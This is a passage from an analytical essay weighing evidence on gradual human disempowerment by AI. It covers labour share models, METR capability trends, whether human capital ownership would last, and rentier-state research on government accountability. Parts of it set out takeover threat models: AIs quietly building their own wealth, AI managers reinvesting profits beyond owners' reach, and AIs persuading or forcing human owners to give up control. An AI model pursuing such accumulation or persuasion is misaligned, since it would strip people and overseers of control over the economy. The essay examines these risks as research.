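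Their figures for the past show why today's labour share is a poor guide to the end state. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Labour's share of income fell only from 65% to 58% over that period, because two forces nearly cancelled out. Each time a machine took over a task, some income moved from workers to the owners of machines. But machines also got much better at the tasks they already did, which made those tasks cheap and moved income back to the work that only people could do.

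The task percentages are the weak part of this evidence. Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic", and they describe the numbers as preliminary. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that figure falls to 0.1 points. The labour share comes from ordinary national statistics, and Kulveit and colleagues also cite a figure of around 60% for more than a century. They take its stability as a sign of how much the economy has needed people. On Jones and Tonetti's account, the share could also stay stable through a great deal of automation.

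They then project their model forward in three versions. If machines eventually do every task, the labour share falls to zero and growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always require people, the labour share rises to 100%, because human work becomes the only scarce thing. In the middle version, people's share of the work keeps shrinking but never disappears, and they continue to receive about 64% of income. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth and income per person are practically the same in all three versions for the next 75 years.

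So proponents need to show more than that AI will do most work, because in this model the last few percent of tasks determine whether workers end up with all of the income or none of it. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks may still need people for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building, and playing professional sport. Sport is the safest of these because spectators want to watch people, whereas a good enough robot could do the rewiring.

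The model may also understate the harm to workers because it treats them as interchangeable, so anyone who loses one task can move to another. In practice, the last human tasks might suit only a small number of people, and everyone else would gain little even if labour's share of income were 100%.

Not everyone accepts the slow timetable, either. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model would approach 10% a year by 2040. Income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks still needed people. No real economy can do that, so the equations must break down before then. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists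 and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint.

Both camps can use the same equation. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that growth will not speed up much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links, and he concludes that the large gains will take time. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) focuses on the end of this process, when automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks. It argues that the rollout will be slow only if automating those tasks takes far more computing power and data than automating the first tasks that speed up growth. We cannot tell from the equation or past labour shares how hard the final tasks are for AI.

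A skeptic can also hope for new kinds of work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that automation pushes people out of old tasks, while new tasks at which people have an advantage restore demand for human work. This has often happened, but it will continue only if people have an advantage at some of the new tasks, and proponents expect them to lose that advantage.

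### What AI can do

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is the time horizon, published by the testing organisation METR. METR records how long people take to do a set of tasks, many of them in software, and calculates the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. In METR's January table (METR 2026), the horizon was 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. The horizon of the best models has doubled roughly every four months.

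By May the best models had become too good for the test. METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The chart could not show whether a model near that limit was slightly or enormously better than the last one.

Equal steps on the chart may not mean equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the recent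 growth, because the usual assumption holds fairly well above 30 minutes.

In November METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

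These are small tests in an unusual field, and METR's staff may be hard to please. But the tests bear directly on Narayanan's claim, because designing evaluations is the kind of work he expects people to keep, and so far they support him. Proponents can reply that models have quickly become good at many other things they once did badly. Repeating the same test over several years would help most.

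A second line of evidence comes from inside AI companies. The writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work because they favour clear-cut tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that it handles much shorter tasks there than METR's chart would suggest. The length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew from June to October, but far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted, and the gap was widening.

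A METR investigation of Anthropic points the other way. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.) METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. It reported no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

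Naam and METR may both be right. Naam looks at how long a task AI can finish in messy daily work, while METR looks at how fast Anthropic's models improve. Models could improve faster and still often fail at long assignments. Naam says he uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Neither finding provides much evidence about nursing, plumbing or running a school, where AI would also have to progress for proponents to be right about near-complete substitution.

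The METR investigation matters more to people whose argument depends on slow progress in AI itself. Narayanan exempts a "discontinuity" such as recursive self-improvement from his argument, but he doubts that it would change much quickly. He says a company might achieve it in the lab without anyone losing their job the next day. Hospitals would still run clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years, and firms would still have to reorganise.

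### What firms and workers have done with it

Firms use AI for much less than it appears able to do, partly out of habit. But Narayanan suspects that people who try AI at work and give up on it know something its developers don't. They complain most often that it is unreliable. An AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time might do seven out of ten kinds of task perfectly and always fail at the other three. A firm could then give it the seven. Or it might fail at any task 30% of the time, and somebody would have to check everything. The benchmarks his team looked into did not distinguish between these cases.

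Narayanan's team therefore measured reliability separately, in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. They tested whether an agent gave consistent results, coped with small changes, knew when it had failed, and avoided irreversible failures, such as deleting a company's live database. Reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points over the period, while accuracy rose dramatically. This finding supports the forecast of slow adoption better than the history of electricity does, because it concerns AI itself. However, better models could fix the reliability problem, and Narayanan hopes they will.

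Programmers took up AI early, so software is the best place to look for what happens next. Narayanan divides their work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. He estimates that writing and debugging make up perhaps a third of the total. If AI did that third instantly, deciding and delivering would still take as long as before, so each engineer could finish at most one and a half times as much, even if the amount of code grew tenfold. Counting lines of code therefore overstates how much useful software AI adds.

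Employment has so far held up better than some famous predictions suggested. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that radiologists would soon be obsolete, but their numbers have grown even as they have enthusiastically adopted AI. Narayanan says that machine translation nearly matched human translation almost a decade ago and that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. He and Kapoor looked at companies that blamed AI for layoffs and found that all of them were under financial pressure. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, the journalist Derek Thompson pointed out that American unemployment was still under 5% and economic growth was average.

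Most of these facts don't favour either side. In the accounting example, people gain when AI does one task and lose when it does both. AI still seems to do only part of the work of radiologists and programmers, and at that stage both proponents and skeptics would expect demand for them to hold up. Thompson also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says AI cannot yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish, not even a translator's. If Chollet is right, translation shows only that a job can survive when AI does most of it. Nobody has yet seen what happens to an occupation when AI can do all of it reliably and more cheaply than people.

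Employment totals can also hide early damage. A firm that needs fewer junior staff can stop hiring long before it dismisses anyone, so an occupation may look healthy while young people can't get into it. A translator may keep a job but earn less for correcting machine translations than for translating from scratch. Any test of whether work is losing its value should therefore include pay and entry-level hiring as well as the number of people employed.

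Narayanan also points out that employment in software engineering has grown roughly 10,000-fold since the days of machine code, even though each new generation of tools made programmers far more productive. This growth is weak evidence about the future because the profession started out tiny and none of the earlier tools could decide what to build.

### Telling delay from safety

Early prosperity would be only weak evidence against the proponents. Duvenaud expects AI to improve life for the average person in the short run by making goods and services cheaper, and he thinks this period might last a long time. He expects serious trouble only later, when the machine economy grows so large that people must compete with it for something basic such as land or power.

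That makes his forecast hard to test. If both good and bad wages fit the theory, wages are weak evidence for or against it. The skeptics have a similar problem, because someone who predicts decades of slow change can explain away almost any new AI model by saying that firms haven't adopted it yet.

The accounting example suggests a way out, because its rows differ in both output and people's share of income. When AI takes over only the drafting, output rises modestly and people's share goes up. When AI takes over the checking too, output rises more than fivefold and people's share collapses. A falling labour share alone could have many causes, including weaker unions or higher rents, and fast growth alone might come from better machines that still need people to work with them. The two together would be much harder to explain if human judgement were still the bottleneck.

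The work that people move into would provide evidence even earlier. Suppose accountants stop drafting and start reviewing AI drafts. If Narayanan is right, their judgement should become more valuable as the drafts multiply, and their pay should hold up. Proponents would expect firms to soon use one AI system to check another, so the accountants would have to keep moving into a smaller and smaller range of work. Narayanan sees the same pressure in his own profession, where many people want to automate the review of scientific papers. He calls this a trap, because researchers would be giving AI control over the direction of their field.

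Narayanan's warning shows how much his forecast depends on people's choices. He and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction, and he wants laws and politics to keep AI from owning and running companies. Some skeptics count on this kind of resistance, but proponents expect competition to wear it down. Evidence about what AI can do will not settle which side is right, so the record of firms and countries that try to keep human reviewers will matter as much as the next METR chart.

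## Judging whether human ownership would last

If human work loses most of its value, people will have to live on what they own or on what others give them. Davidson thinks ownership would keep at least some humans in charge of the economy. Whoever owns a machine receives the income from it, and so far AIs own nothing. If wages fell to zero, the money that now goes to workers would go to owners, but humans would still receive all of it.

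### Why the income might keep flowing to people

Davidson's argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is simplest if AIs earn no wages, because all income then goes to the owners of capital. The owners don't have to be good at investing, because AI can invest for them.

Companies might instead end up paying AIs. Davidson expects competition to push AI wages down to about what an AI costs to run, because manufacturers can quickly make more chips. If an AI bookkeeper earned $10 an hour and cost $2 an hour to run, running more of them would be profitable until the wage fell close to $2. An AI that spends its whole wage on computing power can't save, so it can't buy land or companies. Davidson adds that if AIs did earn far more than they cost to run, governments could tax more than half of those earnings and give the money to people.

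A commenter on Davidson's post objected that the step about wages would also imply that competition leaves companies with no profit, so no company would ever grow. In fact, some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size. Davidson answered that AI wages would probably end up slightly above running costs. His argument therefore holds only if AI savings stay small compared with human wealth, which makes it less certain than if AIs could save nothing.

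Running costs are also hard to define. Even if nobody paid AIs a wage, an AI-run business might buy more computing power mostly to serve the AI's own aims and record it as an ordinary expense. Davidson agreed that such purchases could shift the economy towards what AIs prefer and would escape taxes on AI income.

Proponents do not claim to have refuted the ownership argument. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he has no conclusive argument that humans would fail to collect some small rent forever. But he thinks they would be very vulnerable, because on paper they would own an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, without running or understanding it.

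### How owners fall behind

Kulveit first replies to Davidson that owners would struggle to keep up with an economy in upheaval. He relies on AI researcher Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which compares future humans to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new industries needed huge investments, so they seemed perfectly placed to profit. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players or irrelevant, in many countries without a violent upheaval.

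One reason is that factories and railways offered much higher returns than land, which had been the main source of wealth, and industrialists who started with far less soon overtook the landowners. Beren doubts that owning a small piece of everything, as people now do through index funds that hold shares in many companies, protects against this in a period of rapid change. Most of the growth then comes from new companies, which an index of existing ones leaves out. Some of the best new companies also need little outside money. Many industrialists borrowed a small sum to buy one factory or mine and paid for the next out of profits, so landowners had little chance to buy in.

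Owners also rarely capture the full value of what they own. When a landlord rented a field to a farmer, both knew roughly what it would yield, so the landlord could charge nearly all of the surplus. But when a manufacturer wanted the same field, only the manufacturer knew what a factory there would earn, so the landlord charged something like the going rate and the manufacturer kept the rest. Beren expects independent AIs to build up their own wealth in this way. Even if owners lost only 1% of the value in each round of investment, they would be left with about 90% after ten rounds and 37% after a hundred. He thinks established owners actually capture less than half of the value in a period of growth.

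Davidson answers that people would go beyond index funds by having AIs search for promising new companies, as venture capitalists do now. He thinks this would fail only if those AIs were seriously misaligned.

The aristocracy is also weaker evidence than it appears. Beren gives no figures for aristocratic wealth, and he and Duvenaud disagree about what happened to it. Duvenaud believes aristocrats became slightly poorer in absolute terms, whereas Beren thinks many of their descendants live better than a lord did centuries ago. A reply to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong objects that aristocrats were never a single class with a single interest. A lord who invested in railways could prosper while his neighbour declined.

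More importantly, the newcomers who overtook the aristocrats were people, who could own a factory and leave it to their children. The analogy shows that one group of owners can replace another, so it applies to AIs only if they can keep what they earn. Beren himself sees little direct economic incentive to build AIs that act for themselves instead of for people, but he expects them to appear anyway, through mistakes or malice, or because people slowly grant AI more autonomy. He and Davidson therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, mainly over whether some wealth will leave human ownership. Even a small amount could matter, as a simple calculation shows.

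Suppose humans hold 99% of all wealth, and AIs acting on their own account hold 1%. Suppose the AI holdings grow faster by a fixed gap, g, measured as continuous growth per year. The human share after t years is

99 / (99 + e^(g × t))

The human share falls to half when e^(g × t) reaches 99, which takes about 4.6 / g years. The table shows the result for two gaps and three starting points, all illustrative.

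| Wealth outside human hands at the start | Years until humans hold half, with a gap of 5 points | Years until humans hold half, with a gap of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | about 92 | about 23 |
| **0.01%** | about 184 | about 46 |
| **None** | never | never |

Making the initial AI holdings a hundred times smaller only doubles the time, while making the gap in growth rates four times larger cuts it to a quarter. Even if Davidson is right that AIs will save almost nothing, his argument holds only if their savings don't keep growing faster than human wealth.

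The gap could arise even if AIs were no better than humans at investing. If both earned the same return, but humans spent 5% of their wealth each year on living expenses while AIs reinvested everything, AI wealth would grow five percentage points faster per year. Someone with modest savings would fall behind quickly, but a billionaire would hardly fall behind, because a tiny part of a fortune that size is enough to live well.

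Humans could still become much richer while their share of wealth shrank. If human wealth grew by 5% a year and AI wealth by 10%, humans would be about 99 times as rich as at the start when their share fell to half. This is relative disempowerment. Beren expects something similar, with a transition of decades or even centuries in which nearly everyone might live in great abundance while humanity's share of the economy fell towards zero.

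### Who the human owners would be

Davidson's argument applies to humans as a group, but it offers little reassurance to people who own nothing. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, is the fullest account of an economy where income comes only from ownership. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. As the rich accumulated capital, each additional piece earned less and workers became more valuable, because a worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer. Once robots can use the hammers, this limit on inequality disappears, and all income eventually goes to whoever owns the robots.

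Trammell and Patel give the distribution of publicly traded American shares in 2023, which suggests how that income might be divided. The last column below adds an illustrative calculation of what each group would receive if all income came from those shares.

| American households by wealth | Share of public stocks | Income compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| **Richest 1%** | 54% | 54 times |
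| **Next 9%** | 39% | about 4.3 times |
| **Next 40%** | 6% | about one-seventh |
| **Poorest 50%** | 1% | one-fiftieth |

On these figures, total income would have to grow fiftyfold before the average household in the poorest half received as much as the average household does now. Many would get nothing, since 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

Owning a house would not help much. Housing makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is almost uniquely useless to an automated economy. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so little of its value comes from the land. The rest comes from the building, which wears out, and from being close to other people, which matters less once nobody commutes to a job. Most poor countries would have a similar problem. They have grown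 quickly by giving their workers better equipment, which would stop working once nobody needs workers.

Ordinary investors also have trouble buying into the companies that may grow fastest. Trammell and Patel pointed out that at the end of 2025, the Sultan of Oman could invest directly in Elon Musk's AI company xAI, but an American with a workplace pension account could not use it to do so. Private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. One cause is that technology and ideas now make up more of a company's value, and small investors can't assess them, while the company may not want to reveal them. Ordinary investors have some indirect access, because public companies such as Microsoft own parts of private ones such as OpenAI.

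A public share offering by a leading AI company would only partly weaken this point. New companies often grow fastest while they are private, so people who buy at the offering have missed that stage, and the next fast-growing company may also be private. An offering also doesn't help people who have nothing to invest. Trammell and Patel expect fewer offerings in a very unequal world, since a company gains little by selling shares to the public if a few people hold nearly all the money.

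In the comments on Davidson's post, someone answering on Kulveit's behalf cited restrictions on who can invest as evidence that living off investments already fails for most people. Another commenter replied that these restrictions apply at least as strongly to AIs. Even a complete ban on ordinary investors would therefore not move wealth to AIs. It would benefit the humans still allowed to invest, so the argument suggests that power would concentrate among them. Davidson agrees that the economics point strongly toward such concentration.

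Trammell and Patel expect this concentration to last. A founder with a new idea can now overtake an heir, but they think that will end once the entrepreneurs are AIs, because investors will own the entrepreneur as well as the company. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* likewise predicts that AI able to replace human labour will further entrench existing powers. Beren instead predicts that new AI-run companies will quickly dilute the old fortunes. Both sides expect AIs to found companies, but they disagree about whether an AI founder will belong entirely to its investors or keep a share for itself.

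### What property is worth without wages

Kulveit's second reply is that property exists only as long as a state enforces it, though he says Americans and Britons tend to think of ownership as very secure. He argues that an economy where people live on investments and transfers depends more on the state than one where they live on wages. Davidson asked why, since the state already has to protect property. The reply was that wages limit the damage from a theft. Someone who can still work will not starve if they lose their savings, but a pensioner who loses their pension might.

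Other critics think property law could not survive the changes it would have to govern. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi lists assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave largely unstated, including that humans remain the main holders of capital and that everyone respects their claims without limit, even to whole galaxies. Zvi also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI takeover, comparing such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, who discusses the essay in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, finds it odd to imagine AI with such extraordinary abilities still obeying the property law of 2025. Some of this criticism does not bear on Trammell and Patel's argument, because they set out to explore what would follow if capital drove growth, not to prove that human ownership would last, but Davidson's argument does depend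 on it lasting.

Skeptics can point out that people already keep property they could not defend by force. Retirees own a great deal, and workers could take it but don't. The rich also have a reason to protect small owners, because a government that seizes ordinary people's savings might seize the wealth of the rich next. Zvi doubts this protection would hold. Governments have often taken the wealth of one group while respecting everyone else's, especially when the group was rich but had little power. AIs or their owners could do the same to other humans while keeping property law in place.

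How safe property must be depends on how long it has to last. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of expropriation is 1% every year. The chance of keeping an asset for a century is then about 37%. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, that chance rises to about 90%. Over a decade, the chances are about 90% and 99%, a difference few investors would notice. Even several decades without expropriation would therefore not show which risk people faced.

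Revolutions wiped out the stock markets of Russia after 1917 and mainland China after 1949, and shareholders lost their investments. Anyone who judges the safety of shares by American or British history is looking at markets that survived. Suppose, again for illustration, that an investor in 1900 had divided their money equally among twenty countries, and that revolutions had destroyed two of those markets over the century. The yearly risk would be about 0.1%, the lower of the two figures above.

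Spreading investments across countries protects an owner only if the countries don't fail at the same time. An investor who lost everything they owned in Russia could still have held American shares. If every major economy came to depend on similar AI systems and stopped needing people at about the same time, a change in how states treated property owned by humans could spread to all of them. The investor would then have a small chance each year of losing everything, instead of a near certainty of losing a small part.

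The yearly risk may also rise as the economy grows. Duvenaud described to Wiblin a family or small community living in luxury on an acre of land that they own outright. More productive uses for the acre keep emerging, such as running millions of simulated minds that many people, or the government, regard as more deserving. Eventually, keeping the land for a few humans looks selfish. Nobody has any reason to take the land at first, so a long period of secure ownership would give the family little evidence about what comes later. The scenario depends on the economy running short of land or energy on Earth, which could take a long time and might never happen if AIs found it easier to expand elsewhere.

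### Owners in name only

People could also still legally own their property but lose the use of it. Kulveit, again replying to Davidson, gives the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors collected customs from about the 13th century. Early kings had a great deal of say over these charges and could spend the proceeds. The authority still collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much it takes or where the money goes.

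Beren sees a milder version of this in ordinary companies. Managers know the business and give it their full attention, whereas an investor with shares in hundreds of companies has little time for any of them. He says investors can do little more than prevent the worst abuses. He expects the problem to get worse with AI managers that think faster than their investors and run businesses that outsiders can't follow. Humans might then lose practical control long before they lose legal ownership.

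Shareholders today, though, often know little about their companies and still receive dividends, which they can spend on anything, unlike the king, who cannot spend customs revenue. Proponents need to explain how owners who no longer run their companies would also lose the ability to spend the profits. One possibility is that AI managers reinvest nearly all of the profits. The share price might rise every year, and any one owner could still get cash by selling shares to another. But owners as a group can take out only what companies pay them. If companies paid out very little, humans could have enormous wealth on paper while directing almost none of the economy's output.

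Shareholders can vote to replace managers who refuse to pay dividends, and large investors sometimes do. This route would work only if something stopped them. They might believe the AI's case for reinvesting, or fear that paying dividends would make the company fall behind its rivals.

The British monarchy lost its power more violently than Kulveit's example suggests, as a commenter on Davidson's post pointed out. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II also defied it, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted much less power. After Louis XVI was executed in France, British kings had good reason to give up the rest of their power when Parliament asked. The commenter thinks the equivalent would be AIs taking over some countries by force while others surrendered without a fight, which is much closer to the familiar story of an AI takeover.

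This objection weakens the analogy considerably. The tax authority shows that a title can last long after its holder has lost the power that came with it, but that power passed to people who could fight for it. Another commenter added that medieval kings had always depended on powerful nobles. The commenter said these nobles accepted a royal court because it settled their disputes, and could remove a king they disliked. On this account, a legal title is secure while it is useful to those who could overturn it, so humans who owned an AI economy would need to know who could overturn their ownership.

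The commenter who raised the violence also described a peaceful influence. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them were sincerely persuaded to give up power. AIs that produced the most engaging books and films might persuade human owners in the same way. But the royal court put up with hostile writers such as Voltaire partly because few witty people took its side. With AI, the commenter suggested, people who wanted to keep human ownership might need only 1% of the resources to produce something about as entertaining as their opponents' work.

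### Whether AIs could become owners

The calculation of AI wealth is reassuring only if AIs start with nothing and never acquire anything, so it matters what the law allows them to own. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an American legal system that still assumes people run companies. Delaware, for example, requires company directors to be human, but Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that make decisions through software, usually on a blockchain. The laws in those two states let software replace human managers, but they don't make an AI the owner of the profits.

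Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a new kind of company that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The human owner would give an AI manager a secure digital key that would let it spend the company's money, make deals and pass limited powers to other AIs. A public register would list the human owners. The main purpose is to establish who is responsible when an AI causes harm, but the proposal also assigns the surplus to the human owner, who could take all the company's assets as dividends and close it down.

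Arbel and colleagues say that if an A-corp did well, its owner might sensibly reward the AIs by letting them use some of its assets for their own goals. The owner would lose nothing on paper, since the company would still own the assets, but would give up some of their use, much as Beren expects. Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps that waste resources to go out of business, leaving those whose managers guard their company's resources carefully. A manager with its own goals would have reason to guard those resources from the owner too. Davidson has said that, without strong evidence that AIs were deeply aligned, he would want any AI-run company to have a human as its ultimate owner. The A-corp meets that condition, but he would also need the owner to be able to get the money out.

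Some writers would go further and give AIs property of their own, because AIs with something to lose would have a stake in the legal system. Zvi thinks that either choice leads to trouble. If AIs couldn't own property, they would find it hard to trade, and the economy would work badly. If they could, the AIs that invested most effectively would end up with all the capital, even if nobody ever violated a human's rights. An A-corp avoids part of this problem by letting AIs trade with property that a person owns through a company.

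Wealth could also leave living people's control without passing to an AI. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to family trusts and charitable foundations that commit to spending slowly. American foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but this would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. They also note that an AI may be easier to bind to a fixed policy than a person is. A founder could leave a fortune to a trust and appoint an AI to carry out fixed instructions. After the founder's death, the trust would keep growing for the benefit of humans, but there might be no living person with the right to redirect it. A country could prevent this by limiting how long such trusts last or by letting courts change their terms.

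Discussing gradual disempowerment, Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps could come to control much of the economy, but argue that the gains from automation might otherwise go to a few AI developers. They add that governments could tax A-corps and share the money, and that voters could keep AIs out of critical industries or allow an A-corp to grow only after it had earned trust. These safeguards all require governments that still do what voters ask.

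## Judging whether governments would still answer to people they do not need

Proponents doubt that governments would keep protecting people whose taxes, work and military service they no longer needed. Skeptics reply that these people could still vote, and could cause a great deal of trouble if they felt ignored.

### What governments get from their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed capable workers and motivated soldiers. The United States, for example, lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after drafting men for the Vietnam War who were too young to vote.

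Dictators depend on their soldiers and police. A dictator who mistreats them, or the families they come from, risks a coup, and officers can refuse an order to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both limits, because machines could watch the population and eventually fight. Workers have similar power over the economy because they can stop working. Woodhouse points out in *You Will Eat The Bugs* that a few thousand airport security staff can disrupt air travel across the United States by staying at home.

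In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the argument to public spending. A government that taxes wages recovers some of the cost of a school when the pupils grow up and earn. If nobody earns wages, that return disappears. Parents may still want human teachers, but the government has less reason to pay for them. They add that a country spending its AI tax revenue on a basic income could fall behind rivals that spend theirs on more AI.

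Much of today's public money comes from taxes on work. The US federal government raised about 35% of its revenue from payroll taxes, 49% from individual income tax and 11% from corporate tax in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Some income tax falls on dividends, capital gains and pensions. If we roughly assume that two-thirds of it falls on wages, taxes on work supply about 68% of federal revenue. In Britain, income tax and National Insurance together raise about two-fifths of government receipts.

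Higher tax rates on the remaining workers could not fill the gap for long. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, so 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when tax rates rise. If ε is 0.5, an illustrative value, the most a government can raise by taxing work is about 46% of national income when the labour share is 60%, and about 9.5% when it is 10%. Rich countries collect about a third of national income in tax on average, so at a 10% labour share most of that revenue would have to come from sources other than taxes on work.

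Irwin and colleagues suggest a token tax, a charge on AI services collected where customers use them. (A token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes.) The tax would apply only to final customers, so a government that relied on it would still need people to buy things. But if people's spending money came from the government, the government would only be collecting part of its own payments back. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such a government would have economic leverage over its citizens, whereas today citizens have some leverage over their government.

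### What oil money did to governments

Some governments already depend little on taxing people's work. These rentier states get much of their revenue from resources, usually oil. If proponents are right, they should answer less to their people than other governments do.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries whose oil exports were larger relative to their economies were less democratic, even after he allowed for other influences, such as Islam, and this was true beyond the Middle East. The same pattern held for exporters of other minerals, but not for exporters of other commodities. This fits the theory, because growing crops for export takes many workers and the money usually goes to private growers first.

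Ross describes several ways oil might have this effect. A government with oil money can tax people less, so they have less reason to demand a say. It can also buy support through public spending, or pay for more police. The evidence on taxation is mixed. Rulers in Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to local merchants after they found oil. But the political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand democracy; heavy taxes had mostly led to revolts.

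Comparing countries can also mislead, because countries like Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil. Saudi Arabia might have remained an absolute monarchy without it. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. If oil harms democracy, growing oil income should leave a country less democratic than it would otherwise have been. They found no such effect over the long run, and some signs of the opposite.

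Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil has made transitions to democracy much less likely since about 1980, though Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies. The political scientist Ranjit Lall reached the same conclusion after using statistical estimates to fill gaps in the data. *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018), on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, raises another possible reason for the timing.

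If control of the income was what mattered, AI would free governments from relying on their citizens mainly once governments collected the profits themselves. Until then, officials might depend on AI companies instead, which would do little to help everyone else.

Later studies disagree about whether the curse exists. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect using several measures of democracy and several statistical methods. Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, argue that most earlier studies used models poorly suited to the theory, under which resource money should help dictators stay in power but need not bring down a democracy. Using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, they found that dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic.

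When oil runs out, a government has to rely on its people again, which tests the premise in the other direction. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries past their peak in production. Ten years after the peak, 33 had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and about 20 points among the larger producers. A collapse in income can bring down a ruler for other reasons, such as unpaid soldiers, but the direction of the change fits the proponents' premise.

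The oil evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than proponents need. Oil money probably helps autocrats keep power, at least since about 1980. There is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into autocracies, and several of the countries leading in AI are established democracies.

### Oil states that looked after their people

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that handled oil well. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who says that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest, capable civil service before it discovered oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

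A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a mineral-rich country where most people are very poor, differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that institutions explain their different outcomes. Norway's government also never stopped needing its citizens, since oil supplies only about 30% of its revenue by Drago and Laine's figures.

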